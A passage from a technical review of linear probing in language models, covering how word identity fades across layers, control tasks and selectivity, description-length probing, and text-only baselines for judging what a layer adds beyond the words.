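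Part of the ordering may reflect how many word cues each dataset contains. Film reviews contain many, and hate speech often contains slurs, but the coin puzzles have no such cues. In each puzzle, a coin starts heads up, people flip it or don't, and the question is whether it is still heads up. With two people, the answer is yes if both flip or neither does. This is the same exclusive-or structure as in Leung's "not wonderful" prompts, so word scores alone can't give the answer.

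But word cues can't explain all of the results. The truth of a statement that a city is in a certain country depends on the pairing, not on either name alone, and accuracy on these statements still rose steeply in the lower layers until it was nearly perfect. The model has learned these facts well and seems to need few layers to combine the names. So "concept depth" mixes at least two quantities: how well individual words predict the label, and how many layers the model needs to work out the rest. A classifier trained on word counts from each dataset would measure the first.

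Jin and colleagues' summary statistic makes it harder to separate word identity from meaning. They define a dataset's "jumping point" as the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 meets this threshold, but a rise from 0.90 to 0.98 does not, although it removes four-fifths of the errors. A dataset with many word cues can have high accuracy from the early layers, so it may have no jumping point.

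### How far word identity fades

Li and Subramani measured word identity directly, in 25 models and six languages. They fed whole sentences to each model, recorded the vector at a target word, and trained one probe to predict the word's lexeme (its base form, "walk" for "walked") and another to predict its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The table gives some of the linear lexeme probe's accuracies in English.

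| Model | Start | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.906 | 0.827 | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.609 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

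Word identity fades with depth, but in the larger recent models a linear probe can still identify about three in four words at the final layer. A direction at layer 20 can therefore draw on plenty of word information. Probe accuracy declines steadily in the older models in the table. In Gemma and Qwen it dips at mid-depth and partly recovers, while in Llama it barely changes between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through. Accuracy also varies by language. Averaged over models, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25 for Turkish, perhaps because Turkish has so many rare word forms.

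Much of this information seems to travel along the residual stream. When Li and Subramani trained probes on the output of the attention heads instead, lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was roughly 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the residual stream. Training causes at least part of the fading. In both models with published intermediate versions, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, lexeme accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

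Inflection accuracy, by contrast, stayed between about 0.90 and 0.98 at all five depths in every English model, and Li and Subramani conclude that models keep grammatical features while losing word identity. They acknowledge that the heights of the two curves are hard to compare, because the lexeme probe chooses among far more answers. The flat curve is also weak evidence of abstraction, because inflection in English is very largely a lexical feature. "Walked" is a past-tense form wherever it appears, and a table of word forms would get most inflections right. The small early rise (from 0.936 to 0.974 in Gemma-2-2B) may come from forms like "put", whose tense depends on the sentence, but Li and Subramani didn't test such forms separately.

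Their control task shows that a nearly flat accuracy curve can miss a large change between layers. The task gives each word form a random label, so the probe can solve it only by memorising forms. At the start of Llama-3-8B, the probe's accuracy was only 0.041 higher on inflection than on the random labels. A quarter of the way through the model, this gap was 0.516, although accuracy on inflection had risen by only 0.06. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the word embeddings as well as the layer's vector, also changes the shape of some curves.

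### The word, its class and the combination

A cleaner test uses words whose form doesn't give the answer away. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took 78 English words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. They averaged each word's vectors separately for its two uses and split every average into four parts:

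$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α is the part that belongs to the word in either use, β is the part that all verbs (or all nouns) share, and γ is the remainder, specific to this word in this class. Suppose that on one coordinate "walk" averages 2 as a noun and 6 as a verb, while "talk" averages 4 and 12. The overall mean is 6. Verbs average 9, so their class component β is +3, and "talk" averages 8, so its item component α is +2. These add up to 11 for "talk" as a verb, but its actual average is 12, so the interaction γ is +1.

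At layer 0 the class and interaction components should be zero, because "walk" has the same embedding in both uses. Houghton and colleagues found an interaction share below 0.01 there in all six of their models, which had up to 1.4 billion parameters. It grew with depth, and at the deepest layer it was 0.10 to 0.25 for noun and verb and 0.05 to 0.09 for subject and object. The class component was never more than about a tenth. The word itself remained the largest component by far, at 0.66 to 0.85 for noun and verb and 0.83 to 0.90 for subject and object. (These are shares of the averaged vectors. In a single occurrence, more than half of the variation comes from the particular context.)

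A small class component can still support an accurate probe, because variation at right angles to it doesn't affect the score. The interaction between word and class is harder to classify as lexical or abstract. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction common to all verbs and then trained a probe within each word. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe still distinguished noun uses from verb uses 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore marks verbs partly in a way they all share and partly in a way specific to each word. The word-specific part isn't lexical by the usual definition, because it changes with the word's use, but it doesn't generalise to other words either.

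To test whether the interaction simply reflects the different contexts in which nouns and verbs occur, Houghton and colleagues predicted it from the vector at the preceding position. This prediction accounted for only 8% to 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer. Both of their categories are grammatical, so they haven't shown that concepts like sentiment or harm behave the same way.

Words were also easier to locate than meanings in a coarser measurement. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a cone around the average direction of each concept's vectors, with a lower and an upper limit on vector length. They then tested each cone on equal numbers of new members and non-members of the concept, and recorded what share of those that fell inside were members. Across the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this share averaged 0.786 for concepts defined by a group of tokens and 0.566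 for categories of meaning labelled by people, where guessing would give 0.5. However, the cone has to be wide enough to include its most distant training example, so a category that includes many different words may score badly even if a linear probe could separate it well.

### The mid-depth valley

Li and Subramani tabulate five depths. Rizwan and colleagues measured word identity in finer steps, in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings for search. Their token-identity probe asks whether a linear map can turn a layer's vector back into the embedding of the token at that position. For a vector *h* it computes

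$$z = W h + b, \qquad s_v = \frac{z \cdot e_v}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}$$

and scores every vocabulary item *v* by the cosine *s* between *z* and that item's embedding. Training starts with *W* as the identity matrix, which already gives the right answer at layer 0, and penalises large departures from it. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and fell to its lowest around the middle. It then partly recovered and dropped again near the end, the same shape as the Gemma-2-2B row in the table.

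Rizwan and colleagues compared this curve with results from their triplets of a sentence (the anchor, *a*), a paraphrase *p* and a near-copy with a different meaning (the distractor, *d*). One anchor is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", and its distractor changes "open" to "closed". They scale each text's vector to length 1 and write δ for the distance between two of them. The triplet success rate at layer ℓ is the share of triplets in which anchor and paraphrase are the closest pair:

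$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\delta_\ell(a,p) < \min\{\delta_\ell(a,d),\ \delta_\ell(p,d)\}\Big]$$

If the distances were random, each of the three pairs would be the closest a third of the time. At layer 0, the success rate can be far lower. Another anchor, "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", has the distractor "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake", which contains exactly the same words. Llama and Gemma add no position information to their embeddings, so the two sentences have identical averaged vectors at layer 0 and the paraphrase can't be closer. Any success on such a triplet in later layers must come from combining words.

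Rizwan and colleagues ran the test on 4,752 of these image captions and on 125,000 triplets from CounterFact. With averaged vectors, success often dipped in the middle layers before recovering. Ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of a model scored about the same up to mid-depth, after which the tuned versions improved faster. On the captions, failures remained common up to the top layer. The models trained for search were almost perfect on CounterFact but still often failed on captions that changed only an attribute or a relation.

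CounterFact is the weaker of the two tests. A typical anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with "Justin Fleming was native to" as the paraphrase and "Andrew Durante is originally from" as the distractor. Only the paraphrase shares the anchor's name, so a model that gives most weight to names could pass without understanding either sentence.

The success rate is therefore lowest in roughly the layers where word identity is hardest to read. This seems contradictory, since one would expect wording to mislead a model least where it has the least information about words. Rizwan and colleagues interpret these layers as a transitional stage, in which the model has suppressed the surface form but not yet organised the meaning. There may also be a more mechanical explanation. The pizza-box distractor differs from its anchor in one word. If a layer represents "open" and "closed" almost alike,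 the identity probe will confuse them, and the distractor's representation will be very close to the anchor's for the same reason. The model would then be failing because it has lost detail about words, rather than because it has kept too much.

### A high-dimensional phase in the same place

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable view of the middle layers. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at every layer of five 32-layer models. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally, so a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

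Their method compares distances to near neighbours. In an evenly filled *d*-dimensional cloud, the number of points within a distance *r* grows as *r* to the power *d*. To take in twice as many neighbours, the distance must therefore grow by a factor of about

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

which is 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten. Cheng and colleagues took extracts of 20 tokens from books, web text and Wikipedia, and applied the method to the vector at the last token.

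In four of the models, dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20. In the fifth, Meta's OPT-6.7B, this high-dimensional phase ran from layer 17 to layer 23. The peak shrank greatly when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and it didn't appear in untrained models, so it depends on something the models have learned about word order or sense. During the phase, probes got worse at detecting which words the extract contained, then improved afterwards. Probes for grammar and coherence reached or came close to their best accuracy within the phase and then stayed there. Cheng and colleagues interpret the phase as the first full abstraction of the input.

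Their tests of whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, or two clauses reversed, bear more on abstraction than their other evidence. These changes leave the word counts the same, so success shows that the model has combined words. The results for sentiment and toxicity are less telling, although they too levelled off during the phase. These probes read the last token, so their accuracy would rise as attention brought in earlier words, even if the probes only detected words like "terrible". The same caution applies to their finding that texts which are neighbours in the peak layers weren't neighbours at the first layer, because the arrival of any context would change which texts are neighbours.

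### Two accounts of the middle layers

Cheng's phase covers roughly 20% to 60% of the depth in most of the models, and Rizwan and colleagues put their valley at 40% to 60%. Both studies find words hardest to recover around there. The low point for expert neurons that Riemenschneider and Frank found at layer 10 of BLOOM-560M fits this too. The two studies' results differ on meaning. Besides the triplets, Rizwan and colleagues ran a public collection of embedding tests at every layer, and performance on classification, retrieval and similarity improved at first, declined in the middle and recovered near the top. Cheng's probes, however, performed at or near their best in the middle.

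One difference is that triplets compare whole vectors, while probes can use a single direction. Suppose a layer represents meaning perfectly along one direction, with a gap of 2 between "open" and "closed". Suppose too that a paraphrase differs from its anchor by 0.1 on each of 4,000 other coordinates, because the wording is different. The distractor is then 2 away from the anchor, and the paraphrase is

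$$0.1 \times \sqrt{4000} \approx 6.3$$

away. The triplet fails even though a probe along the right direction would never make a mistake.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues' classification tests also train a small classifier on the vectors and still show the valley. Those tests are most comparable to Cheng's sentiment probes, which also use trained classifiers, but Rizwan and colleagues averaged over all tokens for ordinary models, while Cheng and colleagues read the last token. This difference in pooling could well explain the conflicting results. In the triplet test, the valley appeared mainly with averaged vectors, whereas with the last token the success rate stagnated or improved slowly over the same layers. Batra and colleagues likewise found that the best layer was early with averaging and late with a summary token. Cheng and colleagues suggest that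 pooling and the type of classifier may explain why their results also conflict with an earlier study by Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues, which averaged over tokens and found meaning concentrated where dimension is low.

The choice of models may matter just as much. The two studies have no models in common, and the middle layers vary between models. In Li and Subramani's table, lexeme accuracy drops by 0.25 from the start to the middle of Gemma-2-2B, but by 0.07 in Llama-3-8B. None of these studies ran both kinds of pooling and both kinds of test on one set of models, so the effects of pooling and model can't be separated.

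A further apparent conflict, over whether the middle layers compress or expand the representation, is easier to resolve. Li and Subramani found that dimension collapses in the middle of Pythia-6.9B, which is one of the models where Cheng and colleagues found a peak. Li and Subramani counted how many principal axes account for most of the variance, and a few coordinates with enormous values can dominate that count. If one coordinate has a spread of 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a spread of 1, a single axis accounts for

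$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + 4095} = 99.6\%$$

of the variance, though the points still vary in every direction. Distances between near neighbours are less sensitive to this, since neighbours have similar values on the large coordinate. In the models with a collapse, Li and Subramani did find such outliers.

Rizwan and colleagues also measured an entropy that reflects how varied the token vectors are within one prompt, and it too was lowest in the middle layers. They compared this with *Layer by Layer* (2025), in which Oscar Skean and colleagues argue that the low-entropy layers hold the strongest representations. But low entropy can't cause the valley in every case, because one of the search models, which lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, had a similar valley even though its entropy hardly changed with depth.

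### The text so far and the text to come

"Meaning" is ambiguous in the later layers, because a language model has to represent what it has read and also prepare what comes next. One example is Anthropic's set of emotion directions, which Sofroniew and colleagues built for 171 emotion words from 1,200 short stories per emotion. At each layer, they averaged each emotion's vectors from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main axes along which emotionally neutral text varies. Most of their tests use a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that, around that depth, the model abstractly represents the emotion that influences the tokens it is about to produce.

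They tested the directions on messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. They read the vector at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, where any signal must have come from earlier in the text. The expected emotions scored highly. But several messages contain strong cues, such as "I want to scream" in the one for anger, so the Tylenol comparison is better evidence that the directions follow the situation.

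These directions are also linked to particular words, but on the output side. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the direction for "sad" makes the tokens "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest that the late recovery in their word probes occurs because the model returns to concrete words as it prepares its output. That explanation fits less well with the recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found, since their probe tests for the token the model has just read, not the next one.

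The distinction affects how a researcher should label the data for a layer sweep. If an angry user writes to an assistant that is about to answer calmly, the message and the reply have different emotions. A probe scored on the user's anger might then lose accuracy in the later layers, even though the model still represents emotion just as clearly, because the emotion it represents there is that of the reply.

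## What do control tasks rule out?

Because word identity stays readable at every depth, a probe at any layer may score well by learning a separate label for each word. A part-of-speech probe, for example, could learn that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb without using anything the model has computed from the sentence. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn labels word by word.

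### Random tags for every word

They worked with the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which linguists marked each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The vectors came from ELMo, a language model from 2018 with a layer of word vectors and two recurrent layers above it. The recipe has four steps:

1. For each word type, draw one tag at random, in proportion to how common the tags are in the real data. "Dog" might get "adverb".
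2. Replace the real tags throughout the corpus. "Dog" is now an adverb in every sentence, in the training and test data alike.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same vectors to predict the new tags.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

Knowing that "dog" is labeled an adverb doesn't help the probe label "cat", so it has to learn each word separately. It can only guess at words that were absent from training, which limits its accuracy to roughly the share of test words it has already seen.

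A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but had a far greater capacity to memorise, and Hewitt and Liang prefer the linear probe. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, didn't help.

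It may seem odd that a linear probe can memorise random labels at all. Suppose there are *n* equally common words with random yes/no labels, and each word has a vector of *d* coordinates unrelated to the others. A linear classifier fitted by least squares then gets roughly this share of its training words right:

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-d}}\right)$$

For 1,000 words, that is 59% with 50 coordinates and 84% with 500. Once *d* reaches *n*, the classifier can fit every label. Llama-3-8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and a small dataset for a concept direction may contain only a few hundred different words. A control probe could memorise the label of every word, so selectivity would be close to zero even if the real probe had found an abstract feature.

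### Two curves that can both mislead

Before control tasks, several studies had found that part of speech was easier to read from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, which was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0, because accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that probes on the first layer can make more use of word identity, which is a good guide to part of speech. The second layer may represent part of speech just as well but make word identity harder for a probe to use.

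They also ran the word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on its output got 96.3% of the real tags right, so by accuracy alone ELMo's second layer barely improves on random weights. But the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6.

Fading word identity can distort any depth profile. If the model computes more about the sentence as word identity fades over the layers, the two changes can cancel and leave the accuracy curve flat. A selectivity curve can instead rise when the property has become no easier to read. For example, if a probe scores 95% on the real task at every layer while control accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, selectivity rises from 5 to 35 points. In Li and Subramani's test of inflection in Llama-3-8B, a fall in control accuracy also accounts for most of the early growth in the gap between accuracy on real and random labels. Conditional probing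 avoids this problem by giving the probe the word embeddings at every layer.

### Random, shuffled and held-out words

Researchers often treat three different checks as interchangeable. A Hewitt and Liang control task gives each word type one random label. A shuffled-label test redistributes the labels among individual examples, so "dog" may be labeled an adverb in one sentence and a verb in the next. A word-disjoint split keeps the real labels, but no word appears in both the training set and the test set.

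| Check | Score of a probe that can only memorise words | What a good result excludes |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per word type | High, if the test words occurred in training | The probe could have done as well on arbitrary word labels |
| Labels shuffled among examples | Chance on new examples | Leaks from training to test data, or faulty scoring |
| No words shared between training and test | Chance on the real labels | The probe relies on labels it learned for particular words |

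Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, so a score above chance on new data reveals a mistake in the experiment. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which studies whether models answer from memory or from a retrieved document, uses this test and reports that its classifier's AUROC returned to chance. The test doesn't measure memorisation of words, though. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) computes selectivity with random labels that aren't tied to any recurring unit. The control stayed near chance at every point in four models, so subtracting it from accuracy took away about the same amount everywhere, and selectivity followed accuracy.

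A control task is easy to confuse with random labelling when the examples are whole texts. Each text usually occurs only once, so giving every text its own random label is the same as labelling the examples at random. To build a control task, the researcher has to choose a smaller unit that recurs, such as a word, a pair of words or a template.

### Should a probe be allowed to memorise?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task looks nothing like language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random label never changes. They also point out that the best solution is a lookup table with no trained parameters. It returns the label that a word had in training and gives new words the most common label. If 5% of the test words are new, and the most common label is right for 15% of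 those, the table scores

$$1 - 0.05 \times 0.85 = 95.75\%$$

Hewitt and Liang could accept this, since their own account gives nearly the same ceiling, and a control task doesn't need to resemble language to estimate how accurate a lookup table would be. But the missing ambiguity affects the scale. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a network with two hidden layers on ELMo's layer 0, where each word has a single vector. It got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, because a single vector can predict a tag that never varies for a given word but can't distinguish the two uses of "love". Selectivity was therefore −2.6, so we shouldn't expect a probe that reads only words to score zero.

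Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language. They would always use the most accurate probe, because they define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vectors *R* reduces uncertainty about the tag *T*. A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on that amount. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence *S* from them, so

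$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

and the model's vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Applied to each layer in turn, this would make every depth profile flat, for any property, as long as the layers kept all sentences distinct. What differs between layers is how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this but leave open how to measure it. Their defence of memorisation is reasonable if the aim is to find out what information a model holds. When the question is whether a direction tracks words, memorisation is one of the explanations under test, and a researcher needs some estimate of it.

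### Counting bits

Voita and Titov do propose a measure of ease. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code, Alice sends a small block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on with ever larger blocks. Suppose there are *K* possible labels and *B* blocks, the first of which holds *n*₁ labels. Write *q*ⱼ for the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block *j* gives to the correct label. The total length is then

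$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B}\ \sum_{\text{labels in block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$ A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. Take 1,000 yes/no labels, which cost one bit each while the probe is guessing and 0.044 bits once it gives the right answer a probability of 0.97. If the probe learns the rule after 10 examples, the total is about 54 bits. If it needs 500 examples, the total is about 522 bits, even though its final accuracy is the same.

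For ELMo, Voita and Titov obtained these results with the two-hidden-layer probe:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, while the code lengths differed fivefold. A different code, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe designs, so researchers don't have to search for a design with high selectivity.

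The layers are still hard to compare. The code for the real tags is shortest at layer 1, where accuracy is also highest, but the gap in code length between real and random tags is widest at layer 2, where selectivity is also highest. Word identity can make the real tags quicker to learn at layer 1, so description length doesn't separate the contribution of word identity from that of the sentence.

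### Is the control score the probe's own?

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a model can't have learned random tags, so any success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this with OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. It compared ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. That method places a series of trained vectors, called a prefix, before the text to get GPT-2 itself to output the tag.

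The prefix had the lowest selectivity of the methods tested. It got 94.28% of the real tags and 74.48% of the random ones right, a difference of 19.80 points, compared with 40.81 for a linear probe. But when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, the prefix got only 13.14% of the real tags right, barely more than always choosing the most common tag would, while the linear probe still got 38.84%. The untrained model therefore suggests that the prefix learns the least by itself, the opposite of what selectivity suggests.

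The results on the random tags explain the contradiction. The prefix's accuracy on them fell from 74.48% with the trained model to 7.66% with the untrained one, so memorising does not depend only on the method. The prefix is an unusual case because it works through the model's own layers, which may be no use to it when their weights are random. But the linear probe's control accuracy also fell, from 48.75% to 35.76%, and that of a probe with hidden layers fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. A control score therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors, which is also why ELMo's two layers gave different scores with the same probe.

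### Controls in recent work

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked models about imaginary worlds in which, for instance, smoking prevents lung cancer. In the control-task check, linear probes recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 98% of the time. The paper's main text describes the control labels as "randomly shuffled", but according to the appendix, each recurring pair of a cause and an effect got one random label, whichever way round the question put them. Selectivity was between 0.302 and 0.361 in eleven models.

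Only 13 of the 31 pairs occurred in both training and test data. If all 31 were in the test set and equally common, a control probe that memorised every shared pair and guessed the rest would score

$$\frac{13 + 18 \times 0.5}{31} = 0.71$$

Selectivity would then be at least 0.27 however much the probe could memorise, so the reported values are only slightly above the minimum the split guarantees. Ding and Zhang note the partial overlap and say that the check doesn't exclude every lexical or template shortcut. In another test, they phrased the questions in five ways and trained a probe on each phrasing in Qwen2.5-7B. Every probe was perfect on its own phrasing, but accuracy on the others averaged 67.2% and was sometimes no better than chance. Random labels for cause-effect pairs couldn't have revealed this dependence on phrasing, because that control doesn't change the phrasing.

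*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applied control tasks to 12 properties in two Pythia models. For seven of them, including part of speech, the same words appear in the training and test data, so the control probe can succeed by memorising. The other five are statistics, such as how likely a token is given the one before it. For these, the researchers ensured that no token, pair or triple appeared in both sets, so memorising can't help the control probe. Selectivity scores therefore have different meanings for the two groups.

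Even a split with no shared pairs can leave a simpler route open. Every token in a test pair also appears somewhere in the training data, and the probability of a token given its predecessor has a part that depends on that token alone:

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1})$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the part of the full quantity that depends on the combination of tokens. In the best layer of Pythia-1B, a probe explained 82% of the variation in the full quantity for pairs and 63% in PMI. For triples, the figures were 76% and 18%. Much of the probe's apparent success with triples probably comes from what single tokens and pairs already predict.

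*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to a shortcut based on position rather than word identity. Its probes predict whether a vector from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when the researchers copy it into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every vector at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so a probe can beat it only by telling those vectors apart. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

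A similar control for words would shuffle the real labels among prompts that contain the same word. If a probe for harmful intent did no better on the real labels of "kill" prompts than on shuffled ones, it would be detecting nothing beyond the word. The test requires both harmful and harmless prompts for each word, which most datasets for concept directions don't have.

### When similar words share a property

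High selectivity shows that a probe scores well above what it could achieve by memorising arbitrary labels for words. The property may still be lexical, because real labels are seldom arbitrary. In the earlier example of 1,000 words with 50 coordinates, approving and disapproving words might lie 2 apart along one direction, with a spread of 0.5 within each class. A linear probe at layer 0 could then classify about 97.7% of the words correctly by sentiment but only 59% by random label. Its selectivity would be almost 39 points, even though its input is only single words. Leung's layer-0 sentiment probe would score well for the same reason.

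Part of speech, the original test case, can largely be predicted from the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues compared the vectors of a multilingual BERT with fastText embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In English, fastText reduced uncertainty about the tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT reduced it to 0.23, so single words supplied most of the information. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. Some of those results reflect the difficulty of training probes on limited data, since BERT's vectors should in principle contain everything that the word alone provides. Still, Hewitt and Liang measured their selectivity of 26 points on a property that one fixed vector per word predicts very well.

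A word-disjoint split has the same limit, as a study of spelling illustrates. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, such as the two p's in "apple". They argue that control tasks don't apply because no word appears in both the training and test data, so the probe can't use memorised answers. Accuracy was above 80% at most layers in all their models.

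Their argument holds for whole words, but longer words can still share fragments. A probe that reads the last token of "kindness" might have learned from other words that "ness" contains two s's. But Datta and colleagues also tested single tokens, with no overlap between the training and test sets, and accuracy in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B was above 90%. The probe had evidently learned something that tokens with similar spellings have in common. The number of p's in "apple" is still a lexical feature, because a word's spelling doesn't depend on its context, even though the probe can predict letter counts for words outside its training set.

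## How much does a layer add beyond the words in the text?

Spelling and part of speech depend almost entirely on single words, yet a probe for either can do well on the checks in the last section. A more direct test is to compare how well a layer predicts the label with how well the words alone do. Some researchers score a classifier trained only on the text and subtract its score from the probe's. Others give the probe the word information along with the layer's vector and measure how much the layer improves the prediction. On the same data, a probe on the layer alone can score far below the text classifier even though adding the layer to the word information improves the prediction.

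### Classifiers that read only the text

A text-only baseline usually starts from word counts. Tsatsos used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, the number for word *t* in text *x* is

$$\text{tfidf}(t,x) = n_{t,x}\,\log\frac{N}{N_t}$$

where *n* is how often the word occurs in the text, *N* is the number of texts and *N*ₜ is the number that contain the word. "The" occurs in nearly every text, so its number is close to zero. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, from the same training texts as the probe. Tsatsos also tried word pairs, runs of characters and the length of the prompt alone. The length check costs almost nothing, and it would expose a probe that succeeds only because texts with the property are longer.

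*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's accuracy at its best layer, and counts only the excess as evidence of information inside the model. Picking the best layer on the test data would favour the probe, so *Why2Speak* (2026) picks it using only the training data.

How much a probe adds beyond the words varies a lot between properties. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classifies short descriptions into ten emotions. TF-IDF got 54.6% right and a probe at layer 11 got 63.6%, so words alone could account for most of the probe's advantage over chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels from simple recall upwards, and there TF-IDF scored 73% and the probe 90%. For sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what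 they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes beat TF-IDF by 0.03 to 0.08 in AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma-3-12B. The difference can also vary within a property. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes for the kind of step a model is taking in its written reasoning. The probes beat the text classifier overall in all three models, but the text classifier was slightly better at spotting steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce those steps with stock phrases.

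A text baseline should use all the text available to the model. *Why2Speak* uses probes to predict whether a model will decide to intervene, and compares them with a TF-IDF classifier on the prompt. The probes are only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasons in writing, but much better afterwards. The paper takes this as a sign that the model works out its decision while reasoning. That may well be right, but by then the model has also written text that the classifier wasn't given, and that text may state the decision. A classifier given both the prompt and the reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

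The same problem may affect a layer sweep by Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They trained probes in five models for facts that bear on blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. In the three larger models, the probes beat TF-IDF on the scenario text at most layers. In one scenario, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two buildings to strike. The platoon leader knows that there are workers in one of them, but the general doesn't. If the baseline reads only the scenario, as its name suggests, it has to give the same answer about foreknowledge for both officers. The probe can give different answers because its prompt also asks about one particular person.

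### Why subtraction can go below zero

A text-only score is the same at every layer, so subtracting it lowers the whole depth profile without changing its shape. If word identity fades with depth, as Li and Subramani found in most models, the fading still lowers the scores of later layers, even where those layers have computed something new.

An example with 100 tokens, half labeled "yes" and half "no", shows how badly this can fail. The embedding has one informative coordinate, where +1 indicates "yes" and −1 indicates "no". It is right for 90 tokens and wrong for 10 exceptions, which are split evenly between the labels. A later layer has a coordinate that is +3 or −3 for the exceptions, always with the correct sign, and 0 for all other tokens.

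| What the probe reads | Correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Embedding alone | 90 |
| Layer alone | about 55 |
| Embedding and layer together | 100 |

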